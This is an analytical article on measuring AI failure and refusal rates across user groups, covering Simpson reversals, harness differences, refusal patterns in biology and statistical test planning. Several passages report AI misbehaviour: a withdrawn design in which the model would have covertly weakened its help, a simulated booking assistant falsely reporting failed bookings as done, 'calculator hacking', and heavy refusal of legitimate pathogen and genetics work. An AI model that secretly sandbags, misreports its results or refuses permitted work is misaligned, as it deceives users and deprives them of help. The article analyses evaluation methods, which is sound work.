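Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this drop came from a policy change that allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and for code to exploit a vulnerability still went to Opus.

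The same announcement describes the 85% reduction as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim than the one in August. Both claims could be true if such requests made up most of the earlier fallbacks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) left out the qualification and reported 85% fewer interventions for "medical or biology questions". A research biologist who read that would have expected a bigger improvement than the announcement promised.

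On release day, LatchBio, a bioinformatics company, tested Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks in 10,552 runs. The model answered seven of 100 tasks on one test of drug-development work and refused every task in the company's long-running set. The benchmarks contain no everyday requests, which would lower the failure rate, but they resemble a researcher's work much more closely than exam questions do.

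Refusal rates also varied greatly within biology. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks about pathogens, and often refused to interpret human genetic variants linked to disease or drug response. It never refused tasks about laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish, and it rarely refused to write data-processing code. A single refusal rate for all biologists would hide the fact that virologists could hardly use the model while mouse geneticists might never notice the safeguards.

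Vetted life scientists can apply for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable but with looser safeguards, though at its launch only some US organisations had access. When virologists switch to Mythos, their requests will no longer count towards Fable's fallback rate, so the rate will fall even if Fable doesn't change.

Failure rates differed much less between professions on work that the safeguards rarely affected. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports success rates for Fable 5 of 40.9% in corporate law, 46.4% in management consulting and 47.7% in investment banking. The legal tasks may have been harder, so the seven-point gap is weak evidence that the model serves lawyers worse.

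### Limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a limit on help with building leading AI models. The first version of its *system card*, the developer's report on its safety tests, estimated that this limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations", as Mowshowitz quotes it. If those organisations made all the affected requests and sent 0.1% of total traffic, the limit would have applied to 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of traffic, it would have applied to 3%. We can't tell which is closer from the share of organisations alone.

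The model would have deliberately weakened its help without telling users, so they could not have measured the failures themselves. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic apologized and promised a visible fallback instead (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

The June 11 revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the visible safeguard but gives no traffic estimate for it. The 0.03% figure therefore applies only to the earlier design, which Anthropic abandoned within days. The replacement's rate is probably higher, because Anthropic said people could probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses and keeping it robust would mean more false positives.

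### When an agent fails with one tool

An agent's failures can also be concentrated in tools it rarely uses. An agent may use a web browser and a command line in almost every task, but a *connector* to a company's own booking or billing system in very few. Suppose that it fails on 1% of calls to common tools and on 40% of calls to a connector that receives 0.5% of all calls. The overall failure rate is then 1.2% per call. If the agent cannot recover from errors, a task with 20 calls to common tools succeeds 82% of the time, while a task that also needs three calls to the connector succeeds 18% of the time.

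One likely cause is that models are less familiar with some tools than others. A model has seen many examples of common commands in training but perhaps none of a company's in-house system, so it has to work out what each setting does from a short description. It can also misuse a specialist tool that has good documentation. In one of LatchBio's tasks, a genetics tool included changes as short as 20 base pairs by default, but the correct count required a cut-off of 50. Fable 5.1 changed the setting, while Opus 5 left it at the default. This kind of mistake produces a plausible number and no error message.

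Even when a tool reports an error, the user may see only the agent's summary. The simulated booking assistant's false claims that failed bookings had worked depended on the user not seeing the error, and OpenAI's calculator hacking was also hard to spot from the reply. Fallbacks can be hard to see too. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log, so evaluators who read only the answers could credit Fable 5 with Opus's work.

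Tools also depend on *state*, meaning what has already happened in the system. A command that worked yesterday can fail today because a login has expired or a colleague has locked a file. If the tool's reply leaves this out, the agent has to guess. A test that starts every task from a clean copy of the system will miss such failures. A replay in which another model generates the tool's responses may also miss them, unless that model reproduces the tool's quirks.

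One failed step can spoil a long task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% when partly finished work earned credit and 41.7% under strict scoring. An accountant who needs a completed invoice will care more about the strict score.

The application around a model can matter as much as the individual tools. In Snorkel AI's results for MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of the tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The benchmark has 101 tasks, so Astra passed 16 in Codex and eight in ChatGPT, and chance could account for much of the difference.

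LatchBio found a larger difference between *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and run its commands. On one biology benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. If only one run in 100 used Pi, the pooled refusal rate would be 17.1%, which would hide from Pi's users that their own rate was almost three times as high. Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tested. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so a developer cannot assume that a difference between harnesses found with one model will hold for the next.

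The platform can also change what happens after a refusal. Inspect is a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to its documentation, its automatic fallback works only through Anthropic's own API, and the setting has no effect on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. An evaluator could therefore record an answer on one platform and a refusal on another for the same request.

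Many of the refusals in LatchBio's tests came after the agent had started work, typically after it had run four commands. About 40% of these late refusals came in runs that had opened .h5ad files, which store data on individual cells. This suggests that the files' contents may have triggered the classifier. To calculate a failure rate for .h5ad files, LatchBio would also have to count the runs that opened one and finished normally.

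## When a change in the mix of users reverses a comparison

Developers also use pooled failure rates to decide whether a new model is better than the one it replaces. This comparison can favor the worse model if the two models served different mixes of users. For example, a new model can be worse for everyone but still have a lower pooled failure rate because the small group's share of use has fallen from 5% to 2%.

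| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for most users | 1% | 1.2% |
| Failure rate for a small group | 10% | 12% |
| Small group's share of use | 5% | 2% |
| Pooled failure rate | 1.45% | 1.416% |

The new model has the lower pooled failure rate only because a smaller share of its conversations were with the people both models fail most. This is a *Simpson reversal*, in which one model does better in every group but worse in the pooled figures because the two models had different mixes of users. With these failure rates, the reversal happens whenever the small group accounts for less than about 2.3% of the new model's conversations. Failures can themselves shrink this share if people who keep getting bad replies stop using the product.

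Even the old model would have seemed to improve if it had stayed in service while the small group shrank. Its pooled failure rate would have dropped from 1.45% to 1.18%, almost a fifth, with no change in its failure rate within each group.

### Comparing both models on one mix

The usual remedy is *direct standardisation*, in which an analyst applies the same set of user shares to both models' per-group rates. On the old mix, the new model's rate is 0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 12%, or 1.74%, against 1.45% for the old model. On the new mix, the rates are 1.416% for the new model and 1.18% for the old one, so the new model fails 20% more often on either mix.

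In the same calculation, replacing the model raised the pooled rate by 0.29 percentage points, and the shift in users then lowered it by 0.324, leaving a small net fall that looked like an improvement.

A developer can avoid the problem by assigning users to the two models at random, which gives both about the same mix. A replay like OpenAI's can make the mix identical by having both models answer the same conversations. Neither method requires anyone to name the groups, but standardisation corrects only for groups the analyst has named. If the "most users" row contains a smaller group whose share also changed, the standardised comparison can still be wrong.

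### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians have known about such reversals for more than a century. According to *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025), Edward Simpson described the effect in 1951, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had mentioned similar effects in 1899 and 1903. The name "Simpson's paradox" dates from 1972.

In a well-known comparison of two kidney stone treatments, treatment A succeeded for 93% of patients with small stones and 73% of those with large ones, while treatment B succeeded for 87% and 69%. Yet B had the higher overall success rate, 83% against 78%, because doctors tended to give A to the patients with large stones, who were harder to treat. Weighting each treatment's two success rates by the shares of small and large stones among all 700 patients gives 83% for A and 78% for B.

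Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, list several variants of the paradox. In Yule's version, a difference appears in the total but not within any group, as with the unchanged model above. They also warn against counting the same reversal twice. In the real datasets they searched, 20% to 48% of the reversals were redundant, often because two labels picked out the same records. A reversal found by country and another found by language may therefore be the same reversal.

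*De-paradox Tree* (2026) uses the name more loosely, also applying it to cases where the groups disagree, so that the overall trend matches some groups and contradicts others. Two models can produce that pattern even when they serve the same users, and standardisation won't remove it.

### Models that suit different groups

Suppose model A fails in 0.5% of conversations with most users and 20% of those with a small group, while model B fails in 1% and 5%. If the small group's share is w, the pooled rates are

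A: 0.5% + 19.5% × w

B: 1% + 4% × w

The two pooled rates are equal when w is 0.5 / 15.5, or about 3.2%. A has the lower rate below that share, and B does above it.

| Small group's share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.695% | 1.04% |
| 3.2% | 1.12% | 1.13% |
| 5% | 1.475% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2.45% | 1.4% |

Each of these comparisons is correct for its own mix of users. If a developer's users match the top row, choosing A would cut overall failures by a third but quadruple them for the small group. The developer cannot tell from the pooled rates whether that is acceptable.

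This can happen only if each model is better for some group. Write aₖ and bₖ for the two models' failure rates in group k, and suppose that A's rate is lower in every group. On a common mix, the difference between the pooled rates is

r_B − r_A = Σ wₖ(bₖ − aₖ)

Every bracket is positive, no share is negative, and the shares add up to one, so the sum is positive. A therefore has the lower pooled rate on every mix. Combining the two sums into one works only if both models have the same shares, which is why a Simpson reversal needs two different mixes. If A is worse in even one group, B will have the lower pooled rate on a mix made up mostly of that group.

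The proof applies to true failure rates that stay fixed within each group. Measured rates have a margin of error, and a group's true rate can change if its members start asking for different things.

### How far a shift can move the pooled rate

A developer who knows the per-group rates can calculate how bad the pooled rate could get. Suppose a fraction d of all use moves between groups. Replacing a conversation from one group with a conversation from another raises the chance of failure by at most the difference between the highest and lowest per-group rates. The rest of the use is unaffected, so

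new pooled rate ≤ r + d(r_max − r_min)

For the old model in the first example, the pooled rate r is 1.45% and the groups' rates differ by nine percentage points. If 2% of all use moves to the small group, the pooled rate rises to 1.45% + 0.02 × 9%, or 1.63%. The pooled rate can reach the limit whenever the group with the lowest rate accounts for at least a share d of all use. To find d for a past shift, an analyst adds up the absolute changes in all the groups' shares and halves the total.

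The same reasoning shows how much the mix of users can change before a comparison reverses. Model A leads model B by 0.5 points among most users and trails by 15 points in the small group, a difference of 15.5 points. When the small group has 1% of use, A leads by 0.345 points overall. A stays ahead as long as the group's share of use grows by less than 0.345 / 15.5, or about 2.2 percentage points. If the share has grown by more than that between past releases, the developer shouldn't count on A staying ahead.

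If use can shift to a group that nobody has tested, r_max could be as high as 100%. A shift of 1% of use could then raise a pooled failure rate of 0.1% to as much as 1.1%.

### Measures that are not simple averages

The proof fails for measures that weight the groups by different shares for each model. One such measure is precision, the fraction of a monitor's alarms that are correct. Suppose two monitors screen the same conversations in English and Thai.

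| | Monitor A: correct alarms | Monitor B: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Thai | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Both | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

Monitor A is more precise in each language but much less precise overall, because the monitors raised different mixes of alarms on the same mix of conversations. A comparison of failure rates that count only answered requests can reverse in the same way, because two models may refuse requests from different groups.

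Developers use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called AUC in earlier sections) to judge *uncertainty scores*, numbers that should be higher when a model's answer is more likely to be wrong. Here the AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random right one, with ties counting as half. When the answers come from several tasks, many of the pairs being compared combine a wrong answer from one task with a right answer from another, while the AUROC for a single task includes no such pairs.

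Suppose a model answers maths and history questions and gets half of each wrong. Score A ranks every wrong answer above every right one within each subject, so its AUROC is 1 in both. But it gives every maths answer a higher score than any history answer. Score B has an AUROC of 0.8 in both subjects and uses the same scale for each. If the subjects are equally common, half of all pairs of a wrong and a right answer come from a single subject, and A ranks them all correctly. In the other half, A ranks the pair correctly only when the wrong answer is the maths one, which happens half the time. A's pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75, while B's is still 0.8.

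In general, A's pooled AUROC minus B's is

Σ_g Σ_h w_g w_h π_g(1 − π_h)d_gh / [p(1 − p)]

Here w_g is the share of task g, π_g is the fraction of its answers that are wrong, and p is the fraction of all answers that are wrong. d_gh is A's chance of ranking a wrong answer from task g above a right answer from task h, minus B's chance of doing so. If A beats B within every task, the terms that compare a task with itself are positive, but the terms that compare different tasks can be negative and outweigh them.

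*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) looked for such reversals in 11,019 saved answers from Stable LM 2 12B, a small open model. The answers came from four tasks: academic subjects, school maths, trivia and questions about a passage. The study compared 35 uncertainty methods in 595 pairs and split the answers in half. In 239 pairs, the method that did better in the first half also did better within all four tasks in the second. For 66 of these pairs, or 28%, some mix of the tasks reversed the result.

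Reversing a comparison can require a substantial change in the mix. One method, which used the probability the model had assigned to its own answer, beat a rival within every task, and by 0.08 when the tasks were equally common. Reversing that result by at least 0.01 required moving at least 13% of the answers between tasks in the first half of the data and 17% in the second half.

All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers replaced each method's raw scores with their ranks within each task, so that 0.9 meant "more uncertain than 90% of answers in that task". With scores on this common scale, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of the within-task differences, so a method that does better on every task also does better on every mix. However, ranks discard any information about which task is riskier.

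The reversals also depended on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong. For the questions about a passage, the main analysis counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. Of 62 reversals in the first half of the data, only 13 appeared again in the second half under all three definitions of a correct answer. The researchers also compared four ways of detecting an image classifier's mistakes on distorted pictures, in pairs, at three levels of distortion. In 15 of these 18 comparisons, the same method won in all four families of distortion and on every mix of them. The language-model result shows that a method can win in every group and still lose on some mixes, but the 28% is specific to that set of answers.

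Testing pairs of tasks would have revealed all the language-model reversals, but the researchers prove that testing pairs isn't always enough. If a third subject were added to maths and history, and score A's ranges for the three subjects again didn't overlap, its AUROC would be at least 0.75 on any mix of two subjects but only 0.67 on an equal mix of all three. A score with an AUROC of 0.71 on every mix would therefore do worse than A on any one or two of the subjects but better on the equal mix of three.

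Pooled correlations can also mislead. Developers often *quantise* a model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, and then check only whether it still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared measures of quality and safety across compressed versions of six small models. For all 36 pairs of measures, quality and safety rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. One compressed version of Llama 3.2 scored eight points higher on quality, but its refusal rate for harmful requests was 68 points lower. A developer could not have spotted that drop from a pooled correlation.

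### Which comparison answers the question

Whether to use pooled or per-group failure rates depends on the decision. A support team planning for next month's complaints needs the pooled rate for next month's mix of users, whatever caused it. A developer deciding whether to switch the same people to another model needs to compare the models within each group, then weight the results by each group's share of those people.

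The per-group comparison is right for that decision when the group is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both which model people use and how often the model fails. A user's native language can be a confounder, and changing the model doesn't change it. Stone size was a confounder in the kidney study because it influenced both the choice of treatment and the result.

The pooled comparison is right when the model determines which group a conversation falls into. For example, a developer might assign users at random to two models and then sort the conversations by length.

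| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in short conversations | 2% | 1.5% |
| Failure rate in long conversations | 10% | 9% |
| Conversations that become long | 20% | 50% |
| Pooled failure rate | 3.6% | 5.25% |

Here, switching to the new model would increase failures because it leads to more long conversations, where more goes wrong. The figures have the same pattern as a Simpson reversal, with the new model better in both rows and worse overall, but standardising by conversation length would hide the increase in failures.

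The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this distinction into a rule, the *back-door criterion*. Analysts should split the data by factors that together account for any non-causal link between the choice of model and the failures, and never by a factor that the model affects. An analyst can't tell from the failure counts alone which kind of factor they have, because either kind could produce the same table. They have to know how people came to use each model and what the model could have changed.

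### Reversals in AI evaluations

*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 *pull requests*, or proposed changes to software projects, from five AI coding agents. Across all five agents, project maintainers *merged* (accepted) 53.8% of the pull requests that credited a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of those that didn't. This difference mostly reflects the mix of agents in the two groups, and the figures for each agent suggest that human help doesn't do harm.

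| Agent | Requests with a co-author | Merged, with co-author | Merged, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |

Codex submitted 65% of requests, had a high success rate and hardly ever credited a co-author, so it dominated the figures for work without one. Weighting each agent by its overall share of requests in both groups gives success rates of about 70% with a co-author and 61% without. This isn't a Simpson reversal in the strict sense, because the result for Codex agrees with the total. Yu and colleagues use a looser definition that requires only most groups to disagree with the total.

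The standardised figures don't show that co-authors help, either. When the researchers compared requests within the same project, the advantage of Devin's co-authored requests over its solo ones fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. More than half of Copilot's solo requests were unfinished drafts, and most contained a single *commit*, or saved set of changes. Among Copilot requests with several commits, the co-authored ones had an advantage of only 4.8 points within a project, which could be chance. That comparison included just 38 solo requests, too few to rule out a moderate effect. It may also break Pearl's rule, because a human co-author may well add commits, and splitting requests by number of commits would then remove part of the co-author's effect.

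*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the agents with one another on 7,156 requests from the same collection. Maintainers accepted 77.9% of Codex's requests and 61.6% of Devin's. Devin did better on requests that added software tests, by 64.7% to 59.6%, but Codex led by 83.0% to 45.6% on bug fixes. If a team did only these two kinds of work, Devin would have the higher overall acceptance rate only if tests made up more than about 88% of the requests. Devin's lead on tests was also too small to be statistically significant, so a different mix of work is unlikely to put Devin ahead in practice.

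Training can raise a model's accuracy on a benchmark's mix of questions and lower it on a different mix. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models to avoid gender stereotypes and then tested them for other kinds of bias. Half the questions gave enough information to answer, and the right answer to the other half was "unknown". On questions about physical appearance, Llama 3.1 8B improved by 20.25 points when the question gave enough information and got worse by 14.34 points when it didn't. Its overall accuracy rose by about three points, but would have fallen if more than about 59% of the questions had lacked the information. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* describes the results as Simpson's paradox, but the models answered essentially the same questions before and after training, so the mix didn't change. This is instead a mixed ordering, in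 which the model was better before training on some questions and better after training on others, and the overall result depended on the benchmark's even split between them.

Rankings of general-purpose models depend on the mix of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and compares 15 open models on a selection of them. It found that 29.5% of the pairs of models ranked in a different order on science questions than on art and sports questions. Qwen3-30B did best on a test the researchers built for a legal chatbot, although the larger Qwen3-Next-80B had done best on an even spread of subjects.

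A change in the mix of languages can also reverse which AI grader gives higher scores. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026), six models graded the same 55 software tasks in eight languages. Seven of the 15 pairs of graders swapped order between languages. GPT-4o's scores were 35.63 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.25 points lower in Spanish, on a 100-point scale. On a mix of the two languages, GPT-4o would give higher scores overall if English made up more than 24% of the tasks. If a developer changed graders between releases, the language mix alone could therefore determine whether scores rose or fell.

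The researchers propose a correction that needs no human labels. For each grader and language, it removes the part of the average mark that isn't explained by how high that grader's marks are overall or how high marks in that language are overall. On a separate set of questions in seven languages, this raised the graders' agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. But if a grader is better at judging one language, the correction can remove that advantage. It also can't detect an error that all the graders share.

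Many rankings hold up when the mix changes. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examined pairs of models separated by no more than one percentage point. On four of five benchmarks, changing the selection of questions reversed more of these pairs than chance would explain, while the overall rankings stayed stable. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions that uses 500 simulated users, the ranking of 28 systems hardly changed across 16 kinds of situation, although some situations were harder than others. Large leads that hold in every group are therefore fairly safe from a change in users, but a lead of a point or less needs checking on the mix of users expected in practice.

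## How many tests each group needs

An evaluator who wants to check one group separately has to run enough tests within that group, however many tests the model has passed elsewhere. Suppose the model fails a fraction p of the time. The chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time:

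upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. It is standard in drug trials for side effects that no participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or gender.

Suppose an evaluator tests 3,000 conversations, sampled uniformly from all use, and finds no failures. The pooled failure rate is at most 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. A group that makes up 0.5% of use would supply about 15 of those conversations, so the limit on its failure rate is 3 / 15, or 20% (the exact formula gives 18%). Dividing the pooled limit by the group's share, as in the bound r / w, also gives 20%. The evaluator would need to sample about 600,000 conversations uniformly to get 3,000 from this group.

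The rule of three applies only when there are no failures. Each failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate, so more tests are needed to support the same claim.

| Failures found | 95% upper limit | Tests needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 10,500 |

Evaluators have to set the number of tests in advance, because stopping as soon as the failure count looks good makes the limit too low. They should also plan for some failures, because a group with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without one.

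### Claims about many groups

A 95% limit can be wrong up to 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one error grows as a developer publishes more of them. Suppose 50 groups all have failure rates just above 0.1%, and each gets 3,000 tests. Each group has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, which would lead the developer to wrongly declare its rate below 0.1%. The chance that this happens to at least one group is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

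The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the claims. With 50 groups, each limit may be wrong only 0.1% of the time. The chance that any of the limits is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the groups' results are related. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula for the limit after n tests with no failures. If α is the permitted chance of error, the limit is about −ln(α) / n, which is 6.9 / n when α is 0.1%. Each group therefore needs about 6,900 tests with no failures to put a limit of 0.1% on its failure rate, and the 50 groups together need about 345,000.

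| Number of groups | Clean tests per group | Clean tests in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 5,300 | 53,000 |
| 50 | 6,900 | 345,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,900 | 9.9 million |

The number of tests per group rises slowly, so most of the cost comes from having more groups to test.

A developer needs only 3,000 tests per group if it makes a single claim, that all 50 groups have failure rates below 0.1%, and drops the claim if any test fails. If a group's failure rate is actually above 0.1%, its 3,000 tests will include a failure at least 95% of the time. But even if every group failed only 0.01% of the time, the 150,000 tests would include about 15 failures, and the developer could claim nothing. With the correction and 6,900 tests per group, about half of these groups would have no failures, and the developer could still claim that those groups are below 0.1%.

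*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found a similar drawback in a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low. With one threshold for all questions, the system answered 85% of them, but when the mix shifted towards hard questions, it exceeded its permitted error rate in 31% to 39% of trials. Separate thresholds for each subject and difficulty kept errors at or near the limit. With a Bonferroni correction, the system answered only 48% of questions, compared with 58% without it. Neither version exceeded its limit in that comparison, so the correction gave a stronger guarantee but no visible improvement in the results.

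### Dividing a test budget

An evaluator who can't afford thousands of tests for every group has to decide how to divide the ones available. Sampling in proportion to use is the simplest way. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, instead gives the most precise pooled rate for a fixed number of tests. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, it assigns tests in proportion to a group's size multiplied by how much the results vary within it:

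nₖ = n × wₖσₖ / Σ wⱼσⱼ, where σₖ = √(rₖ(1 − rₖ))

Here n is the total number of tests and σₖ is the standard deviation of pass-or-fail results in group k. The table divides 10,000 tests among three invented groups. The last two rows give standard errors, which measure the typical size of the error due to chance.

| | In proportion | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group (90% of use, fails 0.1%) | 9,000 | 7,220 | 3,333 |
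| Medium group (9.5% of use, fails 1%) | 950 | 2,399 | 3,333 |
| Small group (0.5% of use, fails 10%) | 50 | 381 | 3,333 |
| Standard error, pooled rate (points) | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| Standard error, small group's rate (points) | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Neyman allocation can give small groups too few tests because their failures hardly affect the pooled rate. The small group gets 381 tests only because the formula used its true failure rate of 10%, which an evaluator wouldn't know in advance. An evaluator who expected a rate of 0.1% would assign it 42 tests, fewer than it would get if tests were divided in proportion to use. If a short pilot found no failures in the group and the evaluator entered a rate of zero, the formula would assign it no tests, so the main round of testing couldn't reveal the mistake.

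Newer methods estimate how much the results vary. *TS-Neyman* updates the allocation of tests as results arrive. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), a stand-in model answers each prompt ten times, and the method puts more tests where those answers vary. If the stand-in answers one group's prompts consistently and the model under test does not, that group will get too few tests. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used automatic scores to decide which replies people should grade, and found that the same rule could help or harm. On one dataset, the rule reduced the mean squared error by only 3% with one scoring model and 7% with another.

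Estimating the pooled rate as precisely as possible may also be the wrong goal. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation, which pursues this goal, can neglect the prompts that matter most for deciding whether to adopt an update. When testers rarely check a prompt with a large possible downside, evidence for a decision builds up slowly.

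Equal allocation works well for making claims about each group. In the example, it makes the pooled rate only slightly less precise than proportional sampling does, but the loss of precision is greater when there are many groups. With 50 groups, the one with 90% of use would get only 200 of the 10,000 tests. A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum number of tests for every group, based on the failure-rate limit the developer wants to claim, and use Neyman allocation for the remaining tests.

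#### Recovering the pooled rate

After testing some groups more heavily than others, an evaluator can still get an unbiased pooled rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of use, as in the earlier example of stratified sampling. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* gives the same result by counting each failure in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated pooled rate = (1 / N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

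To estimate the overall failure rate, the evaluator weights each tested conversation by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a log of 10 million conversations has a large group of 9 million, a medium group of 950,000 and a small group of 50,000, and the evaluator tests 3,333 from each. Each test then represents about 2,700 conversations in the large group, 285 in the medium group and 15 in the small one. If the evaluator finds 3, 33 and 333 failures respectively, the raw failure rate is 3.7%. The weighted estimate is 3 × 2,700 + 33 × 285 + 333 × 15 = 22,500 failures, or 0.225% of the log. One more failure found in the large group would raise that estimate by 0.027 percentage points, compared with 0.00015 in the small group.

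The estimator works only if every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Companies often review conversations because a user complained or a filter flagged them, and they rarely know those chances. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show the problem using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated the replies. They made rejected replies about twice as likely to enter the sample, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The resulting estimates of satisfaction were biased. A larger sample narrowed the 95% intervals without removing the bias, so they contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

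### Borrowing strength between groups

A group with 15 clean tests has a measured failure rate of zero, but few people would believe that its true rate is zero. *Hierarchical models* give a more plausible estimate by assuming that groups resemble one another. They combine the group's own result with the rate that the other groups suggest:

estimate = γ × measured rate + (1 − γ) × expected rate, where γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

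In this formula, σ² is the variance of the true rates between groups, and d is the variance due to chance in this group's measurement. More tests make d smaller, so the estimate depends more on the group's own results. Statisticians call using data from other groups *borrowing strength*, and the pull towards the expected rate *shrinkage*.

Shrinkage can hide the small, high-failure groups that an evaluator is looking for. Suppose groups fail 1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of one point, and one small group has five failures in 50 tests. Its measured rate is 10%, with a standard error of 4.2 points, so γ is about 0.05 and the shrunken estimate is only 1.5%. But the exact 95% range for five failures in 50 tests is 3.3% to 21.8%, which doesn't include 1.5%. With 3,333 tests and the same measured rate, the estimate would be 8.1%. A very unusual group's estimate stays close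 to the average until the group has enough tests, and small groups have the fewest.

The method is nevertheless useful for estimating many groups' rates at once. Kawano and colleagues first adjusted each group's measured rate using automatic scores, then shrank it towards a rate estimated from the other groups. In one version, the estimate for each task type drew most heavily on other task types in the same benchmark. They tested the method on a benchmark and on human-graded conversations with a deployed agent. Every outcome in both datasets was already known, so they could draw small samples and compare the estimates with the true rates. The shrunken estimates were more accurate than estimates from each group's own data, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the method is accurate across groups, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy for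 an outlier. They acknowledge that the model's assumptions matter most for the smallest groups, whose estimates depend most on data from other groups.

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of estimates from school tests, found in simulations that heavy borrowing increased the error for extremely small groups that differed from the groups they borrowed from. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) similarly warns that a model tuned for the best average prediction can conceal errors in a small subgroup.

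*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, recommends hierarchical models for expensive tests, even those with fewer than 20 results. It also argues that these models need no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because they estimate all the groups together. The models pull extreme results towards the average, which reduces false alarms. But a developer who wants to declare groups safe has to worry more about missing a bad group, and this shrinkage makes a bad group look better.

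Their example also shows that an overall score depends on the choice of weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The simple average across all questions is 78%, because most were about reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate is about 65%, halfway between the two subjects, and Luettgau and colleagues prefer this figure. Each figure matches the success rate in actual use only if users ask the two kinds of question in the proportions used to weight it.

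*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights each subject by its expected share of use. It also starts from a range of plausible assumptions about the failure rates and reports the range of results. If a small group's results vary widely with the starting assumptions, its estimate rests more on those assumptions than on tests. An evaluator who uses any hierarchical model should still publish each group's raw counts and exact limits, so that readers can see what the shrinkage changed.

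### Tests that are not independent

The limits above assume that each test tells the evaluator something new. Suppose an evaluator writes 300 requests and makes ten versions of each by rewording or translating it. The evaluator has 3,000 tests but only 300 different requests, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Statisticians approximate the loss with

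effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

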